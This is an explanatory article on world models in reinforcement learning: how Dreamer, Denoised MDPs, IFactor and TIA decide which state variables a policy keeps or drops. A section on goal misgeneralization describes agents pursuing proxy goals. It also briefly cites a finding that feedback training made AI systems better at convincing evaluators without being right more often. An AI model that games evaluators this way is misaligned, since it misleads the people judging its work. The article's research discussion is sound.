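# Controllable and reward-relevant parts of the state in denoised world models

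## World models, four kinds of information, and goals that fail to carry over

A world model is a learned model that predicts future states and rewards from past observations and actions. An agent (a program that chooses actions, such as a robot's controller) can use it as a simulator to test courses of action that would be slow or risky to try for real. World models belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent uses a numerical reward to learn which actions to take.

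Real observations contain far more than any one task needs. A camera above a robot arm records the arm and the object it should pick up, but also flickering lights and people walking past. A denoised world model splits its representation of the scene into parts, and the agent plans with only some of them. Researchers have mostly sorted the contents by whether the agent can control them and whether they affect reward. People and other agents fit this sorting badly because the agent does not control them, yet their behavior often determines whether its action was a good one.

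### States, actions and rewards in one small task

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a person who wakes up and wants as much sunlight in the room as possible. The person opens the curtain, which scares a bird resting nearby. The day turns out to be sunny, and a jet crosses the sky in the distance.

The *state* is the situation at one moment, in enough detail to determine what can happen next. Here it consists of the position of the curtain, the weather, the bird, and the plane. An *action* is something the agent can do, here pulling the curtain or leaving it alone. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each step, here the amount of light that comes in. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

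Adding a rule for how one state leads to the next gives a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the standard mathematical form of such problems. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. The usual aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

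A single camera image shows only part of the environment's state. It can show where a plane is, but not how fast it is flying or what is behind a wall. The agent therefore has to compute a compact description of the state, called the *latent state*, from a sequence of images and past actions. Every method for denoising a world model is a way of choosing what the latent state should include.

### How Dreamer learns a model and trains inside it

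Several of the methods that split the latent state start from Dreamer, a family of algorithms that learn a world model from images. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, present the third generation, DreamerV3, which they ran on more than 150 tasks with a single set of settings. Its model has a memory $h_t$, which carries information forward from step to step, and a code $z_t$, which an encoder computes from the current image $x_t$:

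$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

The first formula updates the memory from the previous memory, code and action. The second is the encoder. The third is a dynamics predictor, which predicts the code from memory alone, before the image comes in. Together, $h_t$ and $z_t$ form the latent state. From it, one network predicts the reward $r_t$, another predicts a flag $c_t$ for whether the episode continues, and a decoder reconstructs the image.

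All these networks train together on recorded experience. The prediction loss adds up three errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

Two further losses tie the encoder to the dynamics predictor. The dynamics loss moves the predictor's output towards the encoder's code. The representation loss, at a tenth of the weight, moves the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict. Both losses could fall to zero if the latent state held almost no information, because it would then be easy to predict. Hafner and colleagues therefore switch the two losses off whenever they drop below a small threshold, and the prediction loss keeps the latent state informative.

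The policy, a network called the actor, learns from imagined futures. Starting from the latent state of a recorded moment, the actor picks an action and the model predicts the next latent state and reward. This repeats for up to 16 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward still to come after that. With a discount factor of 0.997, a reward about 230 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one, so most of the reward the actor learns to maximize comes from the critic's estimate rather than the imagined steps. Training raises the probability of actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions directly from the latent state, without searching ahead, and the new experience is added to the recordings used to train the model.

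The actor chooses actions from latent states, never from the image, so information missing from the latent state cannot affect its actions. The rewards in an imagined future come from the reward predictor, not the environment, so a systematic error in the predictor distorts what the actor learns to pursue.

Dreamer 4, the newest model in the family, is built quite differently from earlier versions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how it compresses video with a separately trained network and predicts with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. The policy still gets its final training in imagination.

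### What a moving background costs

The image term in the prediction loss covers every pixel. A 64 by 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, while the reward is a single number. If a small robot moves in front of a video that fills most of the frame, the model can lower its loss most by getting the video right. *StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) uses the term reconstruction bias for this tendency of the training signal to grow with the area something covers in the image, regardless of its importance for what happens next.

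*Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) showed the effect by training an earlier version of Dreamer to make the same simulated cheetah run against a plain background and a visually complex one, using world models of half, normal and double size. Against the plain background, size hardly mattered, so even the smallest model could hold everything the task required. Against the complex background, performance was much worse, but it improved with every increase in size. Fu and colleagues conclude that the background was using up the model's capacity. This inference is reasonable, but it is based on the agent's scores, not on a measurement of what the model stored.

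Zhang and colleagues built a test world in which a geometric shape appears at a random place over random video. The agent's actions change which shape it is, its size and its colour, and there is no reward. They trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict each property from the latent state. DreamerV3 encoded the shape's position almost without error, although the position is random at every step and so carries no information about the future. Its encoding of the type of shape, which the agent did control, deteriorated badly over 15 steps of imagination. The representation loss should discourage encoding unpredictable content, but here the image term evidently outweighed it.

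The damage also extends to the policy. In *Contrastive World Models*, Li (2026) ran an earlier Dreamer on three simulated control tasks. The agent performed about as well as the alternatives with the ordinary still background, but made little progress on any task when the background was natural video. These experiments are small, with three random seeds per result, but the same failure occurs in a different kind of model, which infers actions from video. *Segment to Focus* (2026) found that such a model reconstructed the moving background as faithfully as the agent. When its loss counted only a masked region of the image, the agent stayed sharp and everything outside the mask became indistinct texture.

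One obvious remedy is to drop the decoder, as Li's own method does with good results under distraction. However, Hauri and Zenke (2026) report in *Dreamer-CDP* that earlier models without reconstruction did worse than those with it on Crafter, a survival game, though their own version closes that gap. Training on reward alone can leave out information the agent needs to choose actions. Fu and colleagues give the example of a simulated humanoid rewarded for moving forward. The motion of its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but choosing its next movement may require the pose of its whole body. More generally, Kim (2026) states formally in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that a latent state can support accurate prediction of future observations and still lack distinctions that the choice of action depends on.

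The designer needs a principle for deciding which parts of the observations are *distractors*, meaning parts the agent can ignore without changing which action is best.

### The curtain, the bird, the weather and the plane

Wang and colleagues sort information into four kinds, based on whether the agent's actions influence it and whether it affects reward. The morning scene illustrates this classification.

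| | Affects the reward (sunlight in the room) | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions influence it** | Curtain | Bird |
| **Actions do not influence it** | Weather | Plane |

A model that compresses the whole image into one latent state necessarily keeps all four kinds of information. According to Wang and colleagues, the best action depends only on the curtain, and the other three are noise. The plane is clearly noise. The bird is nearly as clear a case, since opening the curtain frightens it but the bird doesn't affect how much light comes in.

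The weather is the interesting case, because it makes a large difference to the reward. Wang and colleagues can discard it because it makes no difference to the choice: however bright or dull the day, an open curtain lets in at least as much light as a closed one. That depends on the details of the task. Suppose pulling the curtain cost a little effort. On a very dark morning the light gained might not repay it, and the agent would have to know the weather after all. Wang and colleagues name exceptions of their own. A sailor should not ignore the wind, which pushes the boat, and a driver should not ignore the traffic lights. They permit the agent to drop an uncontrollable variable only if it evolves by itself, leaves the controllable part alone, and contributes to the reward as a separate added term. (Even the word "controllable" is unsteady in this literature, since some authors reserve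 it for what the agent's latest action changes directly.)

A pedestrian in front of a delivery robot belongs in roughly the same cell of the table as the weather, but is much more like the traffic lights, because whether the robot should drive on depends on where the pedestrian is.

Two kinds of filter follow from the table. A *controllability filter* gives the policy only the part of the state that responds to the agent's actions, which removes the weather and the plane. A *reward filter* gives it only the part that helps predict reward in the training data, which removes the bird and the plane but keeps the weather. Denoised MDPs apply both filters and keep only the curtain.

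### Goal misgeneralization

An agent that chooses well in training may choose badly elsewhere. For example, a household robot might learn the curtain task in homes where a white cord always opens the curtain. The designers' *intended goal* is light, and the reward measures it correctly. After training, the robot moves to a home where the white cord closes the blinds. It crosses the room, avoids the furniture, finds the white cord and pulls it. This behaviour fits a *proxy goal*, pulling white cords, which earned the same reward as the intended goal in the training homes.

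*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first formal account of such cases. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained on a reward $R$ earns little reward in a different environment because it still acts capably, but as though it were optimising some other reward $R'$. In the paper's best-known example, an agent ran past a coin to the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training. The formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour, a mixture of agents that pursue various rewards and a mixture of arbitrary policies that pursue nothing in particular. The agent misgeneralizes if its reward in the new environment is low and the first explanation makes its behaviour more probable than the second does.

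This failure differs from a plain loss of competence, and an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, with a positive reward for reaching the correct next sphere and a negative reward for reaching a wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its competence, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent steered past obstacles as skilfully as before but pursued the wrong goal, following the bot and collecting penalties. It did worse than an idle or random agent, which would usually have finished with a reward of 0 or 1.

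Shah and colleagues, unlike Langosco and colleagues, require that the agent still be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They provisionally judge this by whether a little further training would bring out the ability. They use "goal" to describe a pattern in behaviour, and state that their definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or desire to pursue one.

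A badly specified reward is a separate fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. That training signal favoured the wrong behaviour, so the designers would have to fix it. In the white cord example, the signal doesn't need fixing; the problem is that light and white cords always occurred together in the training homes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly distinguishes an incorrect specification from one that leaves the goal underdetermined. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a single system can have both faults.

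Langosco and colleagues list two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. Neither condition is rare. The agent may still learn the intended goal when both hold, but a proxy has the advantage when it is easier to detect or gives more frequent feedback.

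*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) raises a further worry about planning agents. A better model of how the world changes, which denoising is meant to provide, should reduce failures of competence. But if the reward model that the agent plans with is biased, a better world model can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

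A filter that selects information without using reward can remove something the intended goal depends on, as happened in a small case from Zhang and colleagues. Their default model selects information based on which parts of the image reveal the agent's actions and which stay consistent over time. In a task where the agent must catch a ball in a cup, the ball moves only passively, and the model failed to track it. Average returns were 98 and 114 under two kinds of video background. Adding reward prediction as a third signal raised them to 303 and 304. Zhang and colleagues write that observations alone don't show whether predictable but uncontrollable content matters to the task.

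A filter that keeps the variable may not be enough. The agent that followed the wrong bot did so even though it could see the bot, the spheres and its own mounting penalties.

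## Deciding whether an uncontrollable variable can be dropped

An uncontrollable variable may be a distractor, like the weather in the curtain example, or it may have to be kept, like a traffic light. This depends on how the variable enters the reward, whether it affects anything the agent controls, what the agent can infer from it, and exactly what the agent maximises.

### When dropping is safe

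Suppose the state has two parts. The part $x$ responds to the agent's actions. The part $y$ is *autonomous*, which means that it evolves by itself: neither the agent nor $x$ influences it, and it does not influence $x$. Suppose also that the reward is *additive*, with one term for each part:

$$P(x', y' \mid x, y, a) = P(x' \mid x, a)\,P(y' \mid y), \qquad r = r_x(x) + r_y(y)$$

Let $Q(x,y,a)$ be the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent takes action $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Let $V(x,y)$ be the same sum if its first action is the best one too. The argument works backwards from the end of the task. With one step left, the value is just $r_x(x) + r_y(y)$, a function of $x$ plus a function of $y$. Now assume that the value with $h-1$ steps left also has this form, $V^x_{h-1}(x) + V^y_{h-1}(y)$. Then with $h$ steps left,

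$$Q_h(x,y,a) = \underbrace{r_x(x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^x_{h-1}(x') \mid x, a]}_{Q^x_h(x,a)} + \underbrace{r_y(y) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^y_{h-1}(y') \mid y]}_{V^y_h(y)}$$

The action appears only in the first group of terms. Picking the best action means maximising $Q^x_h$, and $V^y_h$ comes along unchanged, so the value with $h$ steps left is again a function of $x$ plus a function of $y$. The result therefore holds for tasks of any length and, with bounded rewards and $\gamma$ below 1, for tasks that never end:

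$$Q(x,y,a) = Q_x(x,a) + V_y(y)$$

If a sunny day is worth 40 to the agent and a rainy day 5, the sun adds the same 35 to every action. The agent can ignore it. (Letting $r_x$ depend on the action as well changes nothing in the argument.)

The induction comes from Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, but their theorem covers a wider class of problems and permits less. They call a variable *exogenous* if neither the agent's actions nor the rest of the state influence it. Unlike an autonomous variable, an exogenous one may influence the rest. In the letters used here, their reward is $r_{exo}(y) + r_{end}(x,y,a)$, and the value splits as

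$$V_h(x,y) = V^{exo}_h(y) + V^{end}_h(x,y)$$

The second term still contains $y$. The 2018 theorem lets the agent subtract the reward term $r_{exo}$ and solve the remaining problem, and any policy that is optimal there is optimal for the full problem. But the theorem alone does not establish that the policy can ignore $y$, even though the agent cannot influence it. For that, the designer also needs to know that $y$ does not affect how $x$ changes and that the remaining reward does not contain $y$. Wang and colleagues assume both in Denoised MDPs.

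Dietterich and colleagues subtracted rewards to reduce the number of trials a learning algorithm needs. In a cellular network, the operator adjusts settings to keep the number of users with poor bandwidth low, but that number also changes with news, special events and traffic accidents. An algorithm therefore needs many trials of a setting to average out these changes and estimate the setting's effect. By Chebyshev's inequality, $N \geq \mathrm{Var}[B]/(\delta\epsilon^2)$ trials are enough to estimate the average return to within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $B$ is the return of one trial, so halving the variance halves the number of trials this bound requires.

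Subtracting the exogenous reward does not always lower the variance, however. It does so only if

$$\mathrm{Var}[B_{exo}] > -2\,\mathrm{Cov}[B_{exo}, B_{end}]$$

where $B_{exo}$ and $B_{end}$ are the two parts of the return. If the exogenous part has variance 4 and its covariance with the rest is −3, the two partly cancel in the total, and removing one of them leaves a noisier signal than before. In the fully separate case, with a policy that looks only at $x$, the covariance from a given starting state is zero, so removing $r_y$ can only help.

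Dietterich and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding exogenous variables in recorded data. It searches for the largest part of the state whose next value can be predicted from its present value, with the action and the rest of the state adding almost no information. Later algorithms of this kind have been proven correct for states that are linear mixtures of exogenous and endogenous parts. These searches show that the agent does not influence a variable, but not whether the variable influences $x$ or how it enters the reward.

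### Crossing at a traffic light

A traffic light is fully autonomous, since it changes on its own schedule and does not physically move the car. It still cannot be dropped, because the reward for entering the junction depends on the light and the action together.

Suppose red and green are equally likely. Entering on green earns a reward of 1, entering on red earns −10, and waiting earns 0. An agent that can't see the light averages $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-10) = -4.5$ if it enters, so its best policy is always to wait, which earns 0. An agent that sees the light can enter on green and wait on red, averaging a reward of 0.5.

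No additive reward can express this. In an additive model, entering must be better or worse than waiting by the same amount in both lights, but the true difference is +1 on green and −10 on red. The closest additive model in the least-squares sense, with all four cells equally common in the data, predicts for each cell the average for its action plus the average for its light minus the overall average:

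| | True reward | Best additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter on green | 1 | −1.75 | 2.75 |
| Enter on red | −10 | −7.25 | 2.75 |
| Wait on green | 0 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Wait on red | 0 | −2.75 | 2.75 |

The fit is off by the same amount in every cell. It scores waiting 4.5 higher than crossing whatever the light shows, so an agent that relies on it never crosses.

Never crossing is at least harmless, but whether it is the best policy without seeing the light depends on how often the light is green. If it were green 19 times out of 20, entering without seeing it would earn $0.95 - 0.5 = 0.45$ on average, so the best policy would be to enter every time, including on red.

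The data matter as much as the odds. Suppose the recordings come from a careful driver who sometimes waits on green and never enters on red. An additive model in which entering is worth 1 more than waiting, and the light is worth nothing, fits every recorded reward exactly, but it also predicts a reward of 1 for entering on red. So a low reward error on recorded data does not show that the reward is additive, because the data may lack the one combination that the additive model gets wrong. An agent that keeps collecting experience would discover the mistake by entering on red, with a penalty of 10 each time, but an agent that learns only from the recordings would not discover it.

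Additivity is sufficient for dropping an autonomous variable, but it isn't necessary. Wang and colleagues' own example of the curtain shows why. Sunlight in the room is more naturally a product than a sum, since it equals the brightness outside multiplied by how far the curtain is open. On a bright day opening the curtain might add 10 units, and on a dull day 2. The additive condition fails, yet opening is the best action on both days. What matters is whether the difference between two actions,

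$$Q(x,y,a) - Q(x,y,a')$$

ever changes sign as $y$ changes. Under an additive reward and separate dynamics the difference is constant in $y$, so it cannot. In the curtain example it varies between 2 and 10 without reaching zero. The test has to use $Q$, which includes later rewards, and not the immediate reward alone, because an action that pays best now in any weather may use up something that the agent needs later in some weathers.

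Exact additivity is rare, even in experiments that rely on it. In a test by Wang and colleagues, the brightness of a patch of background video disturbs a sensor that feeds into the reward, such as a running robot's speed reading. They acknowledge that the disturbance is not perfectly additive, because the reward is a mostly piecewise linear function of the reading. If the reward stopped rising above a certain speed, for instance, a disturbance that raised the reading would increase the reward for a robot running below that speed but not for one running above it. They consider the additive model adequate in most cases while the reading stays within one linear stretch.

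### Outside inputs that move the controlled part

Even with an additive reward, $y$ cannot be dropped if it affects how $x$ changes, as wind affects the motion of a sailing boat. This is true even if $y$ does not appear in the reward. Researchers have long studied such problems in inventories, power grids and markets, where demand, weather and prices act on the system from outside.

Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, describe the operator of a reservoir who must meet daily demand for water without letting the reservoir overflow. The water level $l_t$ follows

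$$l_{t+1} = l_t + q_t - a_t$$

where $q_t$ is the natural inflow and $a_t$ the amount released. The operator has no influence on the inflow. But take a reservoir that holds 100 units and now contains 90. If 5 units are flowing in, the operator can keep the gates shut. If 30 are flowing in, anything less than a release of 20 causes an overflow. A controllability filter that kept the level and removed the inflow would make the two situations look identical.

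Treating an input as exogenous is a modelling decision. Maran and colleagues note that evaporation depends on the water's surface area and hence on its level, so the net inflow is only approximately exogenous, and only when the reservoir has steep walls and little evaporation. Their other main example is a small investor who buys and sells one stock. The trades change the investor's cash and holdings but not the stock's price. For traders large enough to move the price, they cite earlier work that puts this effect in the reward function rather than in the price process. The price is then exogenous in the model, but the reward depends on the trade and the market together, which is the same problem as in the traffic light example.

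Maran and colleagues keep the outside input and exploit the fact that the agent cannot change it. They measure learning by *regret*, the total reward lost over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy. Let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode, $S_x$ and $S_y$ the numbers of values that the controlled and exogenous parts can take, and $A$ the number of actions. Up to logarithmic factors, the leading term of the bound for a standard algorithm falls from the first expression to the second:

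$$H^2\sqrt{S_x S_y A K} \;\longrightarrow\; H^2\sqrt{S_y K}$$

With 100 water levels and 10 possible releases, the bound shrinks by a factor of about 32. This reduction relies on the strong assumption that the agent already knows how $x$ responds to actions and inputs. The reservoir equation provides this knowledge, but a robot that learns from camera images doesn't have it. Maran and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the dependence on $S_y$.

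The gain comes from reusing observations. After observing one day's inflow, the operator can compute where every release from every water level would have led, and one of the two algorithms updates all these estimates at once. Neither algorithm needs to explore, because the operator observes the inflow whatever action they take. This reuse is valid only if the input would have been the same under a different action. It fails, for example, when a pedestrian slows down because a robot is approaching, since the pedestrian would have walked differently had the robot stopped.

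The gain also depends on the agent seeing the input. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that when the agent cannot see it, learning is as hard as in linear mixture MDPs, a much broader standard class of problems whose transition probabilities are weighted mixtures of known ones. The unavoidable regret over $K$ episodes then grows as $Hr\sqrt{K}$, where $r$ is the effective dimension of the exogenous states. A controllability filter that discards demand or inflow therefore removes the observations that the gain depends on.

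The same work proves that any MDP with finitely many states and finitely many reward values can be written as a problem with exogenous inputs. For example, if a robot's wheels sometimes slip, a modeller can treat the slipping as a sequence of random numbers from outside that, together with the robot's commands, determine its movement. Calling a variable exogenous therefore puts almost no restriction on the problem, and does not justify leaving the variable out.

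### Variables that serve as evidence

The derivation of the safe case assumed that the agent sees $x$. If part of $x$ is hidden, $y$ can be useful as evidence about the hidden part, even when $y$ has no effect on the reward or on $x$.

Rain makes a road slippery and makes people open umbrellas, which have no effect on a delivery robot. If the robot can measure how wet the road is, it can ignore the umbrellas, but if its sensors cannot detect water, the umbrellas may be its best evidence that the road is slippery. Wang and colleagues discuss the general case, in which one independent process affects both the signal and the noise. Their model has to put all three into $x$ to represent the dependencies correctly. They add that a finer split could in theory drop the noise and keep only the signal and the shared process. That works when the agent observes the shared process, but when the process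 is hidden, a robot that ignores the umbrellas loses information about the road.

Denoised MDPs partly address this problem. The encoder that estimates $x$ from an image also receives the previous estimate of $y$. A model that tracks a shaky camera's movement can use this information to estimate the robot arm's true position, and the policy then doesn't need the camera's movement. Wang and colleagues say that their method handles partial observability without extra changes, as long as the encoder's estimates can be uncertain.

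A policy that receives only $x$ can still choose badly, because $y$ may determine what the agent will be able to find out. For example, suppose a robot faces two doors, one of which leads to its charger. The right door gives a reward of 1, the wrong door gives −1, and waiting reduces the reward by 0.1. A sign shows which door is right, but the corridor is dark and the lights run on a timer. If the lights are about to come on, the robot should wait, read the sign and earn 0.9. If they will stay off, it should guess at once, for an expected reward of 0, since waiting would only lose 0.1. The best action depends on the timer, even though the timer doesn't affect the doors or their rewards, because a robot that can't see everything has to plan with what it knows, and the timer affects what it knows about the doors.

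The standard remedy is to use a *belief state*, which is the probability of each possible state of the world given everything the agent has observed and done. Kim states as a proposition that if the agent's latent state is an exact belief state and it knows the transition, observation and reward models, it can compute the best action for any reward that depends on the hidden state. In the example, the belief state covers both the doors and the timer. A smaller latent state has to preserve the value of each action given the agent's whole history. Kim's proposed tests for a model's estimate of the state include occluded objects and cues whose importance appears only later. These tests would also reveal a split that had treated useful evidence as noise.

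### Objectives that are sensitive to risk

Wang and colleagues limit their claim to the usual objective, maximising expected return. This limit matters. Suppose a courier needs at least 10 by the end of the day to pay a bill, and the weather adds a bonus of either 6 or nothing. A safe route earns 5. A risky route earns 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 4. The rewards are additive and the weather doesn't affect either route, so the safe route has the higher expected reward in any weather.

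If the aim is to maximise the chance of reaching 10, the best route depends on the weather. With the bonus, the safe route always succeeds, with a total of 11, while the risky one succeeds 40 percent of the time. Without the bonus, the safe route always fails, with a total of 5, so the courier should take the risky one. An objective that penalises variance also breaks the separation. The variance of a total includes the covariance of its parts, as Dietterich and colleagues' condition shows, and the agent can change that covariance by letting its choices depend on $y$.

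Some forms of caution do leave the result intact. If the agent maximises the expectation of $-e^{-\lambda B}$, a standard way to penalise risk, the exponential of a sum becomes a product, and the factor for $y$ is the same for every action. Designers who add a safety constraint or a target to a denoised model should therefore check the separation again, even if the reward and dynamics are unchanged.

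### Two meanings of "controllable"

Wang and colleagues describe only the part of the state that is both controllable and reward-relevant as useful for control. Liu, Huang and colleagues disagree in a later paper, *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (2023), which presents the IFactor method. They argue that the policy needs everything that affects reward, whether or not the agent can control it.

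The state can be drawn as a graph in which arrows lead from causes to effects. A variable is controllable if an arrow leads to it directly from the agent's latest action, and reward-relevant if some chain of arrows leads from it to a present or future reward. Three propositions link these definitions to statistical tests. All three assume that two quantities are independent in the data if and only if the graph implies it.

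Proposition 1 states that the reward-relevant variables, written $s^r_t$, are the smallest set sufficient for learning a policy. A variable belongs to the set if and only if it still carries information about the return

$$R_t = \sum_{t' \geq t} \gamma^{t'-t} r_{t'}$$

once one knows the last two actions, $a_{t-1}$ and $a_t$, and the previous values $s^r_{t-1}$. Proposition 2 does the same for control. A variable is directly controlled if and only if it still depends on the latest action $a_{t-1}$ once one knows the whole previous state $s_{t-1}$. Proposition 3 combines the two tests, and their four possible outcomes give four kinds of variable. These look like the four cells of the curtain table, but the line between controllable and uncontrollable runs elsewhere.

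Liu and colleagues experimented with a cartpole, a cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. The agent keeps the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. They added a second cartpole that the agent can't control and a green light that it can, neither of which affects the reward. After training, they varied one part of the latent state at a time and looked at what changed in the reconstructed image. Varying the directly controlled, reward-relevant part moved the cart, and varying the part for reward-relevant variables that are not controllable changed the angle of the pole.

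Liu and colleagues classify the pole's angle as uncontrollable, even though controlling it is the whole task. The push acts on the cart in the current time step and reaches the pole in the next, so under their definition the action has no direct arrow to the angle. Wang and colleagues require an uncontrollable variable to be free of any influence from the controllable part. Because the cart moves the pole, their definition places the pole with the cart in $x$ and makes the angle controllable. Both methods give the angle to the policy despite labeling it differently.

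IFactor's label also depends on the length of a time step. If a model recorded only every second step, the push would reach the pole within one recorded interval, and the angle would count as directly controlled. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes no effects within a single step, an assumption that fails when recordings are much less frequent than the causal effects.

The two definitions also classify other drivers differently. Liu and colleagues list surrounding cars among the uncontrollable variables, although they point out that other drivers have to decide whether to yield or block if the agent's car cuts in. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, drivers who react to the agent's car cannot be autonomous.

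| Variable | Changed directly by the latest action (IFactor's sense) | Autonomous (uncontrollable in Denoised MDPs) | Can the policy ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the cart | Yes | No | No |
| Angle of the pole | No, the push arrives a step later | No | No |
| Drivers who react to the agent's car | No | No | No |
| Wind on a sailing boat | No | No, it moves the boat | No |
| Traffic light | No | Yes | No, the reward depends on light and action together |
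| Weather that pays a separate bonus | No | Yes | Yes, if only expected reward counts |

Much of the dispute is about vocabulary. A Denoised MDP that fits its environment correctly has to put the pole, the reacting drivers and the wind into $x$. The traffic light has to go there too, because a sum of two separate reward terms can't reproduce the crossing rewards. This is allowed, since $x$ can, in the extreme case, contain the entire state. Liu and colleagues are right that assuming independent processes is too restrictive, but when the fit is perfect, the assumption makes Denoised MDPs group many variables together in $x$ without losing any of them.

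The methods disagree about the weather bonus in the last row. It affects the return, so it passes the test of Proposition 1 and IFactor keeps it, but the additive theorem proves that the best action doesn't depend on it. If "sufficient for learning a policy" means enough to choose the best action, Proposition 1 is wrong to call its set the smallest, because its test includes variables that help predict the return even if they add the same amount to the return of every action. If the phrase means enough to estimate the value of a state, the proposition is right. Training an actor with a critic, as in Dreamer, may require enough information for both. The critic predicts returns better when the weather is one of its inputs, which makes the training signal less noisy, even though the actor doesn't need the weather to choose actions.

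The disagreement also matters in practice because the fit is always imperfect. Training in Denoised MDPs penalises information in $x$. If the penalty is too strong compared with the reward error, the model of the crossing with the lowest loss can be the additive one, which leaves the light in $y$ and leads to a policy that always waits. Keeping every reward-relevant variable avoids this particular failure. A designer who doesn't know how a variable enters the reward has good reason to keep it, because an unnecessary variable uses capacity and training time, whereas leaving out the traffic light rules out the best policy. But each extra variable the policy can see may also happen to correlate with reward in training and stop doing so later.

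## Splitting the state by reward in Task Informed Abstractions

Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), which Fu and colleagues built on an early version of Dreamer, filters the state by reward. It trains two world models side by side on the same recordings. The *task model* learns the part of the state that is associated with reward, and the *distractor model* learns the rest. The policy receives only the task model's latent state. The split does not depend on whether the agent can control a variable.

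A moving background fills Dreamer's latent state. TIA adds a second model to reconstruct that background, so the first model doesn't have to.

### Two models that draw one image

Let $o_t$ be the camera image, $s_t^+$ the latent state of the task model and $s_t^-$ that of the distractor model. Fu and colleagues assume that

$$r_t = r(s_t^+), \qquad I(r_t; s_t^-) = 0, \qquad p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = p(s_{t+1}^+ \mid s_t^+, a_t)\; p(s_{t+1}^- \mid s_t^-, a_t)$$

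Here $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. So the task part determines the reward, the distractor part contains no information about it, and neither part influences the other. Fu and colleagues give the example of cars on a road and leaves flickering in the wind. The action appears in both factors, so the agent may influence $s^-$, as long as $s^-$ has nothing to do with reward.

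Each model has its own memory, encoder, dynamics predictor and image decoder. The two decoders produce two full-size images, $\hat o_t^+$ and $\hat o_t^-$, and a small extra layer computes a mask $M_t$ with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The final image is a blend:

$$\hat o_t = M_t \odot \hat o_t^+ + (1 - M_t) \odot \hat o_t^-$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. If the mask is 0.9 at a pixel, and the task decoder outputs a brightness of 0.8 there and the distractor decoder 0.2, the blend has a brightness of 0.74. The error of the blended image trains both models.

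At each time step, training maximises one objective per model:

$$J_{\text{task}} = \ln q(o_t \mid s_t^+, s_t^-) + \ln q(r_t \mid s_t^+) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}_t^+$$

$$J_{\text{distractor}} = \ln q(o_t \mid s_t^+, s_t^-) + \lambda_O \ln q(o_t \mid s_t^-) - \lambda_R \max_q \ln q(r_t \mid s_t^-) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}_t^-$$

The KL terms penalise the gap between each encoder and its dynamics predictor, as in Dreamer. The first line is Dreamer's objective with a shared image, and the two middle terms of the second line are new.

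The term with $\lambda_R$ is an adversarial loss. A small network learns to predict the reward from $s^-$ alone. Each training step updates this network several times, and the distractor model then changes $s^-$ to make the network's predictions worse. The prediction loss is $\tfrac12 (r_t - \hat r_t)^2 + 0.92$, where the constant comes from the Gaussian distribution. The adversarial loss favours an $s^-$ that contains nothing useful for predicting the reward, so that the network can do no better than always predict the average reward.

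The adversarial loss alone has a trivial solution in which the distractor model stores nothing, so reward can't be predicted from it. The task model then has to reconstruct the whole image, as in Dreamer. The term with $\lambda_O$ prevents this by training another decoder to reconstruct the whole image from $s^-$ alone. Because that image includes the robot, only the adversarial loss keeps the robot out of the distractor model.

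TIA therefore depends on the balance between the two weights. In the simulated control tasks, Fu and colleagues set $\lambda_R$ between 20,000 and 30,000, to bring a single reward up to the scale of an image with thousands of pixels, and $\lambda_O$ between 0.25 and 2.5. If the distractor model reconstructs the robot as well as the background, the policy loses the information it needs. The agent then acts almost at random, so its rewards are almost random too, and the adversarial loss has no informative signal for moving the robot back into the task model. The risk is greatest at the start of training, when every policy is close to random. If the task model reconstructs the whole image instead, TIA becomes Dreamer with a smaller model. One pair of weights worked for all the Atari games they tried, but the control tasks needed individual settings.

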